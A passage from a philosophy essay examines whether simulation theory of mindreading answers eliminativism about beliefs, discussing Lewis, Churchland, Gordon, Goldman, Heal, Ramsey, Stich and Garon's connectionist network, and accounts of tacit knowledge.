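> ∃!(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

This is the claim that exactly one set of states is related to one another, to perception and to behaviour in the way the platitudes describe. If the claim is true, "belief" names the state in that set that has the relations the platitudes ascribe to belief. Otherwise it names nothing. Lewis allowed for minor errors in the platitudes by requiring the states to fit only most of them.

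On this account, eliminativists have good reason to care about the platitudes, because beliefs exist only if something fits most of those platitudes. Simulation theory doesn't rule this account out. Goldman's 1989 paper says that simulation theory is officially neutral about what mental words mean, and that people might simulate even if those words get their meaning from the causes and effects of mental states. But when he says that eliminativists have lost a premise, he means by a folk theory a set of common-sense generalisations that *define* the mental words. To show that there is no such set, he would have to establish his suggestion that people understand mental concepts mainly from their own case.

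Lewis's account is controversial, however. Many philosophers of language separate what a word means from the theories in which people use it, so on their view "belief" might refer to something real even if most of the platitudes were false. The encyclopedia also points out that Lewis did no research into what ordinary people accept. They might, for instance, think of pain mainly as a feeling that only happens to be connected with behaviour. In 1994 Lewis wrote that finding the principles of folk psychology takes more than gathering platitudes, and that we know these principles tacitly, as we know grammar. That brings him closer to the internal reading, and simulation theorists deny that people have this tacit knowledge.

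It is also unclear how much the platitudes commit anyone to. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends a "minimalist" version of folk psychology, compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science, and argues that this version fits the evidence about how ordinary people understand belief. If she is right, there is a folk theory on the external reading, but neuroscience is unlikely to refute it. Beliefs would then be safe from elimination whether or not people simulate.

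### How people reach a judgement, and whether it is true

Eliminativists do not need to collect platitudes. Stich and Nichols give an example of an everyday explanation: Susan left the building because she believed that it was on fire. This claim about Susan is true only if she had that belief and left partly because of it. The speaker may have reached the claim by simulation, by applying a theory or by a lucky guess, but it is still false if Susan had no such belief.

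Suppose Susan had really gone out to buy lunch. Then the explanation is false, but we would correct it by mentioning another belief, perhaps that the café was open. Many mistakes like this would show that people are bad at understanding each other, but they would not support eliminativism, because we would still be assuming in each correction that the person believed something. Eliminativists say that all such explanations are false, including the corrections, because nobody has ever believed anything.

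People can be wrong on this scale without applying a theory. Villagers might identify witches by throwing suspects into a pond and seeing who floats. They might do this because their parents did, with no idea how witchcraft works or why witches should float. They would still be wrong every time they said they had found a witch, because there are no witches. Jones's pupils in Sellars's story could be just as wrong when they report their own thoughts.

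The third premise is therefore false if "theory" means something that guides the procedure, since the villagers have no such theory and are still wrong about what exists. We could save the premise by using "theory" more broadly, so that anyone who says there are witches has a theory of witches. But then anyone who says Susan believed something has a theory of belief, even if they reached that conclusion by simulation, and the second premise no longer supports the simulation theorist's argument. The argument seems convincing only because "theory" means different things in the two premises.

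Barker has a different argument that simulators cannot be badly wrong. He grants that a simulator acts as if she had a large theory of behaviour. But he thinks this "operative theory" can't be radically misguided, because it reflects the way human minds work. He built a program called ProtoThinker to compare the two approaches. In one conversation, a user tells the program that Brown is intelligent, and that Brown believes Smith is a banker and every banker is rich. The user then asks whether Brown believes that Smith is not poor. The program temporarily treats Brown's beliefs as its own, infers from them that Smith is not poor, and answers yes.

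Barker also built a version in which a separate module, with its own copy of the reasoning system, makes the predictions. The two versions predict beliefs equally well, but a programmer could give the module a badly wrong theory of belief without affecting how the program itself reasons. This isn't possible in the first version, because the program uses the same system to reason and to predict.

This is a good reason to think that people who simulate will be mostly right about what others like them will conclude or do, but a weaker reason to think that others have beliefs. Barker decided in advance that the states his program reasons with would count as beliefs, and eliminativists deny that anything in a human brain does. He also mentions that, as eliminativists often point out, many false theories work fairly well. For example, people who thought that the sun went round the earth could still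 predict when it would rise.

A simulation theorist might also suggest that when we say Susan believed the building was on fire, we may only be describing the world as it looked from where she was. Thomas, in *Attitude and Image, or, What Will Simulation Theory Let Us Eliminate?*, argues that Gordon's version of simulation theory has no use for beliefs understood as distinct things in the mind, and so supports part of what Churchland says. But Gordon's account relies heavily on imagination and pretence, which are also mental, so it does not fit Churchland's larger hope that science will do without the mental altogether. Dokic, by contrast, thinks that ordinary people do treat beliefs as real things, and that simulation theorists need to add a theory of belief to explain why. On his view, the explanation about Susan implies that her belief exists, which an eliminativist can deny. If the explanation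 claims less than that, as Gordon might prefer, it is harder to refute but gives less support to the view that beliefs are real.

### Procedures with false presuppositions

Stich and Ravenscroft found another way folk psychology might be neither true nor false, one that does not depend on simulation theory. If Fodor's little man has only books of instructions for predicting people, his library contains nothing an eliminativist could call false. The same might be true of a connectionist network, which stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Some networks contain information that we could translate into statements, but others may have no single natural translation. Stich and Ravenscroft think that eliminativists who attack the internal theory are therefore betting that the mind works in neither of these ways.

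Stich and Ravenscroft add in a footnote that a set of instructions may still *presuppose* something false. "If the patient is possessed, send for an exorcist" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but there would be no point in following it unless people were sometimes possessed. They suggest that the presuppositions of folk psychology might be a suitable target for eliminativists, though they admit that someone would first have to explain more clearly what a presupposition is.

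Simulation works only if other people are similar enough to the simulator, but Goldman denies that the simulator has to believe they are. He compares the simulator to someone looking at a partly hidden object. When the visible parts line up, we see them as a single object because our visual system follows a rule about continuity. We don't believe the rule, and most of us have never heard of it. Goldman thinks people similarly simulate *as if* others were like them, without using this as a premise.

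This is a plausible answer to the worry that simulators must hold a theory about human similarity. But a procedure can fail even if the person using it has no opinion about why it works. Even if people were not similar enough for simulation to work, that would not help eliminativists much. If Ruth is too strong a chess player for you to simulate, that gives you no reason to doubt that she has beliefs.

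Eliminativists need to show that a different presupposition is false, the presupposition that beliefs exist. A simulator depends on it when she finishes simulating and says what Ruth thinks. If beliefs don't exist, she may still predict Ruth's moves, but everything she says about Ruth's beliefs will be false. So an eliminativist who looks for a false presupposition must show much the same thing as one who attacks the platitudes, that nothing in people corresponds to what we say about beliefs.

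### Churchland's replies

Churchland answered Gordon and Goldman in *Folk Psychology and the Explanation of Human Behavior* (1988). He agreed that people learn an enormous amount about others from their own case. He would expect this if folk psychology is a theory, since people are human beings themselves and have plenty of opportunities to observe themselves. He objected only to the idea that knowing one's own case could make general knowledge unnecessary.

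If it could, he argued, you would be unable to understand anything in other people that you had not experienced yourself. But people born deaf or blind know that others can hear or see, and know in some detail what hearing or sight lets them do. People who have never felt deep grief can often predict how a grieving person will behave. These examples show that people also use some general information. That is a good objection to the view that mindreading is nothing but simulation, though the leading simulation theorists do not hold that view. A blind person's information about sight could in principle be false, but that would not show that nobody has beliefs.

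Churchland also argued that simulation cannot explain behaviour even when it predicts it. Suppose you had a miniature copy of the physical universe that you could use to predict anything in the real one. He says you would not understand why anything happened, and you would have two universes to explain instead of one. He thinks explanation requires a grasp of the general patterns that individual events fall under, so it requires a theory.

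This seems too quick. If you owned the miniature universe, you could remove one thing from it and see what changed. You can do the same with Susan. You imagine being in her place without the belief that the building is on fire, and find that you would have stayed at your desk. You learn that the belief made the difference, which is often all people want to know when they ask why she left. You would probably need a theory to explain why beliefs affect behaviour at all, but most people who explain Susan's behaviour are not trying to do that.

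Churchland's next objection is more damaging. To use yourself as a guide to other people, you have to recognise what is going on in your own mind, which requires a set of categories. He thinks we learn useful categories together with a rough idea of how the things in them behave, because we soon replace categories that don't help us predict anything. Someone who can tell her beliefs from her desires therefore has a theory before she has thought about anyone else.

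Goldman is the most vulnerable to this objection because he thinks a simulator has to classify her own pretend decision. Gordon designed the ascent routine partly to avoid the problem. You might also doubt that a few expectations about your own mind amount to a theory. Still, the objection is the most important reply to the argument about refutation, because it concerns the concepts people use to state their conclusions. If having the concept of belief involves having expectations about beliefs, those expectations could be false even if nobody needs them to predict behavior.

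In the same paper, Churchland changed his mind about what a theory is. He had described folk psychology as a large set of general sentences from which people deduce what others will do. He now thought there was one strong objection to this. Like Goldman, he found it puzzling that people should store thousands of laws and be so bad at stating them. Young children can predict what people will do before they have the language to express such laws, and wolves and lions can anticipate each other although they presumably store no sentences.

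Churchland concluded that little or none of human knowledge, including a physicist's knowledge of physics, consists of stored sentences. He did not take this to show that folk psychology isn't a theory. He suggested that people store *prototypes*, typical examples that other examples resemble to different degrees. Artificial neural networks show how this might work. A simple network has an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. During training it receives many examples, and a learning algorithm makes small changes to the connections to reduce the network's errors. Eventually typical examples of a kind produce a characteristic pattern of activity in the middle layer, and less typical ones produce patterns close to it. When Churchland was writing, networks could already learn to recognise underwater mines from sonar echoes.

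On this view, you understand why Susan left by recognising her behaviour as an example of a familiar prototype, such as a person escaping from danger, rather than by deducing it from a law. Churchland admitted that he could say little about these prototypes, but he supposed that they represent typical combinations of beliefs, desires and preferences.

This change affects Stich and Ravenscroft's argument that we can't call a network's information true or false if it has no natural translation into statements. Churchland would say that the information can still be a bad way of understanding people, and that a better one could replace it. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, also use "theory" broadly, to cover any body of information or misinformation about psychological processes that people have in their heads and use to predict behaviour.

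It seems reasonable to allow that a theory need not consist of sentences, since a map can be wrong even though its only words are labels. To defend eliminativism, though, Churchland still has to show that beliefs are like demons and not like light. He cannot show this just by pointing out that our prototypes are crude or that neuroscientists will have better ones. And if people predict by simulation, they may not be using prototypes of this kind either, so he cannot defend the first claim in the eliminativist's argument with his new account of theories by itself.

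### What eliminativists still have to show

Some critics think that folk psychology could disappear without anyone refuting it. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, compare it to a collection of technologies, which people give up when something more useful comes along. They doubt that neuroscience will soon be more useful. To replace everyday talk of beliefs, neuroscience would have to be simple enough for ordinary people to use in conversation, while keeping enough detail to work better than folk psychology. People still talk in Newtonian terms, even though physicists have found a better theory than Newton's.

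Even if people stopped talking about beliefs, it would not follow that beliefs had never existed. Electric light replaced candles in most homes, but that does not mean candles were imaginary. Churchland therefore needs to show that beliefs do not exist, not only that we could manage without the word.

Simulation theory would weaken part of Paul Churchland's evidence against folk psychology, which was that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. That looks bad for a theory, but it is what we would expect if people predict one another by using their own decision-making, since human decision-making has probably not changed much since then.

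If people understand each other by simulation, it follows at most that eliminativists cannot deny that beliefs exist on the grounds that the theory behind our predictions is false. They can still argue that what people say about beliefs is false, but they need evidence that nothing in the brain comes close enough to what we ordinarily mean by a belief. Simulation theorists cannot rebut such evidence just by explaining how we make predictions.

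## Whether the simulator's own beliefs and desires could be eliminated

Simulation theorists usually state their theory in terms that eliminativists reject. Stich and Ravenscroft, for example, describe the predictor as feeding "pretend" beliefs and desires into her own decision-making system. Eliminativists think that nobody, including the predictor, has beliefs or desires. If they are right, either nobody simulates or simulation theorists have described simulation wrongly.

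Goldman knew he was assuming that people who interpret others have beliefs themselves. *Deflationary Naturalism about Belief*, a chapter on whether simulation theory can explain talk of belief in scientific terms, quotes him making this assumption. He did not think it made his account circular, because he was not trying to prove to a sceptic that mental states have content. That is fair, since his question was how people interpret one another, but it means his account gives a sceptic about beliefs no reason to change her mind.

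### Two devices that predict each other

The method does not seem to need beliefs. Imagine two identical vehicles that carry boxes around a warehouse. Each has a controller that takes in the vehicle's position, load and battery level and outputs a direction. When both vehicles approach a junction, the first receives the second's readings by radio and runs them through its own controller with the motors disconnected. The output is "left", and the second vehicle turns left. The second predicts the first in the same way, and their predictions never fail.

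It is easy to say why. Let *f*(*x*) be the direction that the first controller picks when the readings are *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the direction that the second picks. The first vehicle's prediction is *f*(*x*), and the second vehicle goes in direction *g*(*x*). So the condition for perfect prediction is:

> *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for all readings *x*.

Identical controllers meet this condition automatically.

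Suppose that each controller contains a small circuit that switches on just after the controller has picked left. The programmer has made a screen show "wants to go left" whenever the circuit is on, in an ordinary run or in a simulation. The circuit affects nothing except the screen, so it is not much like a desire, which ought to help bring about what someone does. Anyone who said that the vehicle turned left because it wanted to, and meant the state of this circuit, would be wrong. Yet the predictions are perfect because the controllers are alike, and they would be just as good if the programmer had chosen the words "possessed by a demon".

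Heal has a similar example about hearts, which she uses for a different purpose. Suppose you could disconnect your heart, or carry a spare one, and test how it would respond to three flights of stairs. If other people's hearts are like yours, you could then predict how fast theirs will beat at the top. Aristotle, who believed the heart was the organ of perception and thought, could have made these predictions with a spare heart as successfully as a modern cardiologist.

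### What predictive success is evidence for

Many philosophers, including Fodor, have defended folk psychology by pointing out how well it predicts what people do. When a theory's predictions are repeatedly correct, the best explanation is often that the theory is at least roughly true. An eliminativist therefore needs another explanation for folk psychology's success.

Simulation theory gives eliminativists an easy explanation of why people predict each other well, which is that people are alike. If people don't use a theory of mind to make these predictions, their success doesn't support one. Simulation theory therefore weakens an important argument for the existence of beliefs, as well as an important argument against it.

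A realist might object that the likeness between the predictor and the other person explains only why they reach the same decision, not why someone who wants a banana goes to the store instead of standing on one leg. Perhaps only beliefs and desires can explain that. But this argument relies on how sensibly people behave, not on how well they predict each other. Eliminativists already accept that something in the brain makes behaviour sensible, and they expect neuroscience to discover what it is.

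A better reply is that people, unlike the vehicles, have to sort the inputs correctly. The first vehicle gets the second's readings by radio, but nobody can send you Ruth's state of mind. To predict her move in the chess game, you have to pretend to *believe* that the rook is undefended. If you pretended to *want* it to be undefended, you might look for a way to get rid of the bishop and predict the wrong move. People sort inputs like this all the time, often for strangers and based on a few words from someone else. It would be surprising if they could do it so well with categories that corresponded to nothing.

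Heal points out a difference that the categories might correspond to. Someone who comes to believe that *p* normally stops trying to make *p* true. If you want the door shut, you stop pushing once you believe it is shut. People who sort the inputs correctly separate states that differ in roughly this way, so their labels serve a purpose, unlike the words on the vehicles' screens.

This reply seems right, and it shows that human simulation is more complicated than the vehicles' method, but it is less clear how much of folk psychology it supports. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that those planets do not exist. One reason may be that those astronomers could reliably tell planets from stars. However, chemists who believed in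 phlogiston could also sort things reliably, although there was no phlogiston. They classified charcoal as rich in phlogiston and knew that a candle would burn brightly in "dephlogisticated air", which we call oxygen. Successful sorting is therefore good evidence that there are two kinds of state to distinguish, but those states might lack most of the other features that people ascribe to beliefs and desires.

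The reply also gets less support from Gordon's account, because he thinks people do less sorting. By default they treat a fact such as the puddle as shared, without classifying it as something anybody believes. Gordon compares this to a common way of storing video, in which each frame starts as a copy of the previous one and the system records only the changes. If he is right, most everyday predictions are no evidence for the category of belief, because people make them without using it. The evidence has to come from corrections, such as the one you make for Ruth when she overlooks your bishop.

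### A network with no separate beliefs

The circuit in the vehicles is artificial, but Ramsey and colleagues describe a more realistic way in which common sense might be wrong about what is in people's heads. They argue that folk psychology is committed to a cluster of claims about belief and the other attitudes:

> *Propositional modularity.* Propositional attitudes are functionally discrete states that have content and help to cause other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour.

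A state is functionally discrete if it can come, go or have effects separately from other states. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or Alice might have two reasons to go to her office: to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. According to common sense, she could have gone today only for the second reason, even if the first would have been enough by itself.

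Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, called Network A, that stores information but seems to have no states like these. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen propositions, some true, such as "Dogs have fur", and some false, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave correct answers for some propositions outside its training, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

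Older models of memory often had a separate part for each proposition, so a researcher could delete one proposition without changing the rest. In Network A, each connection helps to store many propositions, and many connections contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur in giving a particular answer. They also trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but they could not identify any one difference as the extra belief.

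A copy of Network A would certainly predict Network A's answers, for the same reason that the vehicles predict each other. So if human memory works this way, people might predict one another well by simulation and still be wrong about beliefs. The mistakes would be in their explanations. Suppose you correctly predict that Alice will go to her office, and then say that she went to see her assistant and not to send e-mail. If her brain is like the network, there may be no fact about which desire moved her. You could not discover this by checking your prediction, because she goes to the office either way.

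It would be harder for such a network to simulate someone different from itself. To predict Network B's answer about fish eggs, Network A would need to add one proposition temporarily without changing anything else. But it has no separate place to store that proposition, and training on it would change connections throughout the network. People seem to do this easily. You can ignore your bishop while you simulate Ruth and remember it on your own turn. On Gordon's account, your brain disconnects a single fact from its planning, which requires something close to functional discreteness. So if simulation works as he describes, that is some evidence that people are not built like Network A.

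The evidence is limited, though, because a larger network might take the pretended fact as part of its input, which would briefly change its activity but not its connections. Such a network might have discrete passing thoughts without discrete lasting beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, which identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the network's pattern of activity when it processes that proposition. They reply that beliefs last much longer than such patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you rarely think about it.

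Ramsey and colleagues claim only that eliminativism is true if human memory works like their network, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell whether it does. A network that handles sixteen propositions is very weak evidence about the brain. They also admit that the network might store propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed, which would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to critics to show that this is likely.

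Even if memory works like the network, it might be better to say that people were wrong about beliefs than that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this is a judgement call. They quote William Lycan, who would give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still say that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. They object that, by the same standard, phlogiston would exist and be oxygen.

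The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less drastic kind of eliminativism, using the example of weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have little use for the category, because it depends on people's interests and cuts across natural groups of plants. One argument in the 1990 paper seems to support at most this kind of eliminativism. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but they share nothing else that would let a scientist who studies such networks put them in one category. That is a reason to think that "believes that dogs have fur" is a poor category for science, like "weed", but not yet a reason to think that nobody believes that dogs have fur.

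### How safe are beliefs on each account?

Goldman thinks people classify their own mental states by introspection. Davies reports that Goldman proposed in 1993 that states like belief have intrinsic qualities that people can detect in this way. But people might detect a quality reliably and still be wrong about the state that has it. If "belief" just means a state with that quality, beliefs exist as long as the quality does, but they might have no more effect on behaviour than the circuit in the vehicles. If "belief" means a state that also represents the world and guides action, detecting the quality does not show that the state does either of these things. Everyone might make the same mistake, so agreement between people would not show that they were right.

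One could object that this worry defeats itself, since someone who misclassifies her own state apparently has a false belief about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, C. D. Broad argued similarly in 1925 that an early form of eliminativism presupposes misjudgements, which are themselves mental states. But a supermarket scanner can register an apple as a tomato without believing anything. An eliminativist can say that introspection goes wrong in the same way, though she must still explain what makes a classification wrong if nothing in the brain has content.

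Gordon's account seems safer because the ascent routine does not require people to detect any inner state of their own. To say that Ruth believes the rook is undefended, you assert that it is undefended while simulating her. If that is all you are doing, an eliminativist cannot refute you by searching Ruth's brain, because you have made no claim about what is in it.

But then it is hard to see how what you said could be true either. Davies compares this with a theory, which he does not attribute to Gordon, that saying "She is in pain" amounts to saying "Ouch" while simulating her. That theory leaves out the fact that it is true or false of her that she is in pain. Heal raised a related problem about sentences such as "If Ruth believes that the rook is undefended, she will take it." Someone who says this does not assert that the rook is undefended, even in a simulation. Gordon suggested that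 the speaker supposes that the rook is undefended while simulating Ruth and then decides what to do, but acknowledged that this does not work for every such sentence. Davies thinks the problem may be solvable. He points out that people use "metaphorically" in similar sentences without difficulty, although it is also unclear what proposition a metaphor asserts.

*Deflationary Naturalism about Belief* raises a different problem, about pretence. Suppose a puppet looks for chocolate in a drawer after someone has moved the chocolate elsewhere. A child can make sense of this by asserting, while simulating the puppet, that the chocolate is in the drawer. But the same assertion would also make sense of a puppet who was only pretending. To tell belief from pretence, the child has to understand that beliefs, unlike pretences, ought to fit the facts. That is a claim about what beliefs are like, so an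 eliminativist can dispute it.

Gordon also mentions beliefs and desires when he describes how the brain plans. He says that one's own mental states provide the input to planning one's actions. He could perhaps say "information about the puddle" instead of "the belief that there is a puddle", and many eliminativists would not object. But his theory would then no longer need beliefs, so it would not protect them from elimination.

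Heal argues that what a thought represents makes it the thought it is, and that at present we cannot think about thoughts in any other way. If so, nobody can describe what you do when you simulate Ruth without mentioning the queen, the rook and what follows from their positions. Networks A and B are less of a problem for this view, because it does not require people with the same thought to share anything that neuroscience could describe.

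However, the content of a person's beliefs does not always show which of them he reasoned from. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either fact would justify his conclusion. By thinking about hotels and trains, you can predict that he will suspect the butler, but not which fact he used. People ordinarily assume that there is usually an answer to which one he used, but there might not be if his memory were like Network A.

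Heal is sympathetic to the idea that no future science could remove the need to simulate, but says she has not made the case for it. She also distinguishes how ordinary people think about thoughts from what thoughts are like in themselves, and accepts that experiments bear on whether our ordinary concepts are workable. An eliminativist could therefore agree that we cannot yet understand each other without mentioning thoughts, and still deny that thoughts exist. The eliminativist would then have to explain why a way of thinking we cannot do without is wrong about nearly everything it describes.

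### Does Gordon's account help the eliminativist?

Eliminativists make a modest claim, that propositional attitudes are not fundamental to human thought, and an ambitious one, that science will do without the mental altogether. Nigel Thomas, in *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?*, thinks that Gordon's account supports only the modest claim. But the modest claim is the eliminativists' main reason for accepting the ambitious one, so if Thomas is right, Gordon's account supports the premise of their argument and conflicts with its conclusion.

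The support for the modest claim seems weaker than Thomas suggests. If Gordon is right, people can talk about beliefs without thinking of them as things in the head, so the fact that they talk this way is not evidence for or against such things. The ascent routine would work as well for someone whose brain stored every belief in a separate place as for someone whose memory was like Network A. Thomas also says that Gordon's later work challenges the idea that thinking is computation with symbols. If that challenge succeeds, it bears on what is in the head, but it goes well beyond an account of how people understand one another.

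Thomas seems to be right that Gordon needs imagination. An eliminativist might reply that the vehicles don't need it, since they only run their controllers with the motors disconnected. But to simulate Ruth, you have to consider a board without the bishop while the real bishop is in front of you. That state is about something, and aboutness is one of the features of belief that eliminativists have found most suspect.

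Philosophers usually explain how imagination can be about things by relating it to attitudes such as belief. If they are right, anyone who denies that beliefs exist may also have to reject imagination, and Gordon's account along with it. Thomas tries to avoid this with his own theory, which treats imagery and imagination as forms of perceptual activity and explains directly how they can be about things. An eliminativist who wants to keep Gordon's account needs that theory, or another that explains how imagination can be about things without relying on attitudes such as belief.

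## Whether simulation is tacit theory after all

The simulation theorist's reply to the eliminativist assumes that simulating someone is different from applying a theory about her. In 1987 Daniel Dennett questioned this with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what you will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics you know. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. He thought that both require knowledge of the thing you are imitating, and that this knowledge must be something like a theory.

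In the encyclopedia's version of the example, someone holds the false theory that no bridge can carry more than its own weight. When she imagines a three-ton elephant walking onto a two-ton bridge, she therefore imagines the bridge collapsing. She learns nothing about bridges, because her theory already determined the outcome. If imagining being Ruth, your opponent in the chess game, works the same way, all your predictions about her could rest on a false theory of mind.

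Heal and Goldman both answered that you can simulate a person without a theory because you are a person yourself. Nothing in you behaves like a suspension bridge, so you have to work out its behaviour from what you know. But you can think about the chess position yourself, and if Ruth thinks as you do, you will reach her conclusion without any information about how either of you thinks. Goldman calls this process-driven simulation. According to Robins's *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Goldman introduced the idea to answer Dennett.

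That seems to be a good answer to Dennett. But critics have since argued that people need a theory to set up a simulation, and that running the simulation amounts to using a theory.

### Setting up a simulation

Frank Jackson made the first of these objections in *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999). He argued that if simulation works only because people are alike, you have to assume that Ruth is like you, and you would get that assumption from a general principle about human psychology. Davies and Stone formulated such a principle, which they call the Me-You Principle, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse* (2001). Roughly, if you would be in a certain mental state in some situation, then anyone else in that situation will, other things being equal, be in the same state.

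One reply is that a process can depend on a fact without representing it. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, but as the encyclopedia points out, it does so without any knowledge of chemistry. Likewise, your simulation of Ruth can succeed because she is like you, even if you have no view about whether she is. This shows only that simulators don't need to believe the Me-You Principle. Some may well believe it, and Robins reports that many simulation theorists now accept it as a background assumption.

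Accepting the principle that people are psychologically alike does little to weaken simulation theorists' case against eliminativists. The principle is a piece of psychology, since it is about people's mental states, but it does not specify what mental states there are or what they do. If it is false, people are less alike than simulation theorists suppose, but that is no reason to think they lack beliefs.

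Spaulding uses the phrase "threat of collapse" for a different problem, which arises when people explain behaviour by simulation. You see John making fun of Mary and wonder why. You imagine liking her and wanting her attention, then disliking her and wanting to humiliate her, then not caring about her and wanting only to amuse yourself. You might have done what John did in any of these states, or to distract Mary while you stole her wallet. Spaulding argues that simulation gives you no way to tell which explanation is most plausible, or when to stop trying new ones. She concludes that you need other information, such as what John is like and how he has behaved recently, and she thinks most people who study mindreading would agree.

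Gordon had suggested a way to choose that needs less information. Under his "principle of least pretending", which Stich and Nichols quote, people prefer the explanation that departs least from the world as they take it to be. You consider the wallet only if something about John's behaviour doesn't fit the simpler explanations. This may be how people usually stop looking for explanations, but the one they settle on can still be wrong, especially when the other person's motives are unlike their own.

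So Spaulding is probably right that simulators use some stored information about people, and that information can be false. For instance, you might wrongly believe that boys who tease girls always like them, and so misjudge what John wants. But you can correct that mistake only by attributing some other desire to him. The information people use to choose between candidate beliefs and desires therefore doesn't give eliminativists much to attack.

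### When someone tacitly knows a theory

A stronger objection is that a simulator uses a theory of mind even after she has chosen her inputs, simply by letting her own mind run. This objection relies on an account of tacit knowledge that philosophers developed for language. Robins explains that such an account has to distinguish a person who uses a theory from one who behaves as if she did, and to identify which theory she uses among those that would give the same results.

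Davies illustrates this with reading aloud. Suppose someone correctly pronounces the first letter of "dancer", "delusional" and every other word she knows that begins with *d*. She may have a rule for pronouncing *d*, or she may have memorised the words one at a time. Gareth Evans, whose idea about how people know their own beliefs Gordon adopted, proposed that the difference lies in the causes of what she does. If a single state in her is responsible for how she begins all these words, she tacitly knows the rule. If each word has a separate cause, she does not. Davies turned this proposal into a general account:

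> A person *tacitly knows* a theory if and only if she has a separate internal state corresponding to each of its principles, and these states produce her conclusions in a pattern that matches how the conclusions follow from the principles.

Suppose a theory has two principles, *A* and *B*. One prediction follows from *A* alone, another from *B* alone, and a third only from both together. Someone who tacitly knows this theory has a state *a* that helps produce every prediction that depends on *A*, and a state *b* that does the same for *B*. If she lost *a*, she would stop making the first and third predictions but would still make the second. If she had instead memorised the three predictions separately, she could lose any one of them and keep the rest.

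Psychologists can look for patterns like this without examining anyone's brain. For example, they ask people to read aloud invented words such as "gebful" and "gebic", which nobody can have memorised, and infer from the pronunciations which rules the readers are following.

Under the definition, the states can take any form, sentence-like or not, as long as they have the right effects. This was deliberate, since nobody expected to find the rules of English written out in the brain. But it also makes the definition very easy to satisfy.

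### The theory in a spare heart

Heal showed how easily you could predict how fast other people's hearts will beat at the top of the stairs if you carried around a spare heart to test. It seems obvious that you would not be using a theory of the heart.

But several features of the heart affect the result, such as its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle. A good textbook would have a statement about each of these, and each feature affects your predictions just as that statement would affect those of someone using the book. If the muscle became stiffer, a whole group of your predictions would change together while others stayed the same, just as a cardiologist's would if she revised what she believed about muscle. Each principle has its own corresponding state, and the pattern matches, so by the definition you tacitly know a theory of the heart.

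Heal claims that you have a theory of hearts when you can use a heart to answer questions about hearts. Just having a heart is not enough, since everyone has one and few people know any cardiology. She adds that it is hard to think of anything that could contain more information about hearts than a heart.

The same reasoning applies to minds. If you can run your own decision-making off-line and read off the result, you have a tacit theory of decision-making, so Goldman's process-driven simulation is a kind of theory-theory. Heal did not welcome this conclusion, and thought it showed that people had framed the dispute wrongly by asking what mechanisms in the head produce our predictions.

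Robins says that Christopher Peacocke, like Davies and Stone, would avoid the conclusion about hearts by allowing tacit knowledge only in systems that represent things. A heart doesn't represent anything. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't help simulation theorists much, because a person's decision-making does use representations, such as those of bananas and grocery stores.

### Could an embodied theory be false?

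Heal noticed two ways in which the theory in a spare heart differs from ordinary tacit knowledge. It makes no sense to suppose you have forgotten part of it, and it "seems guaranteed to be true", at least if the hearts you predict are like the one you carry. She still counted it as tacit knowledge of a theory, and thought these differences made it better than the ordinary kind.

The second difference matters a great deal for eliminativism, which requires that people have a theory of mind and that the theory be false. Heal's argument implies that people have such a theory even if simulation theorists are right about how they predict each other. But that theory can't be false of the mind that contains it or of any mind that works the same way.

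The guarantee follows almost trivially from the assumption that the hearts or minds are alike, so it is less impressive than it sounds. If disease damaged your spare heart, your predictions about healthy people would go wrong, and we could say that you now had a false theory of healthy hearts. Similarly, you might have a false theory of people who think very differently from you. But eliminativists say that folk psychology is false of everyone, including the person making the predictions, because nobody has beliefs.

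By the definition, a simulator tacitly knows whichever theory matches the causes at work inside her. If Aristotle had carried a spare heart, he would have tacitly known some modern cardiology, even though he taught that the heart was the organ of thought. Similarly, someone might tacitly know a true theory of the brain that does not mention beliefs, and still say false things about beliefs.

An eliminativist who accepts Heal's argument can't say that people tacitly know a false theory of belief just because they simulate. If people's decision-making has separate parts that do what the folk theory says beliefs and desires do, then a simulator tacitly knows the folk theory, but the theory is roughly right about how people work. If decision-making has no such parts, perhaps because memory is like the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained on facts about dogs and fish, then the folk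 theory is wrong. But in that case the theory doesn't match what happens in the simulator either, so she doesn't know it by simulating.

None of this proves that beliefs exist, even in the first case. The definition requires only that the states have the right pattern of causes and effects, and two theories about different things can share a pattern. In the warehouse, a programmer could relabel a vehicle's states as wants or as demonic possession without changing how they affect one another. On Lewis's account of what mental words mean, the right pattern would be enough, since beliefs are the states that play a certain part in it. But the match does not explain what makes the simulator's states about anything, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks that a belief must also be about something.

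### Changing what counts as a theory

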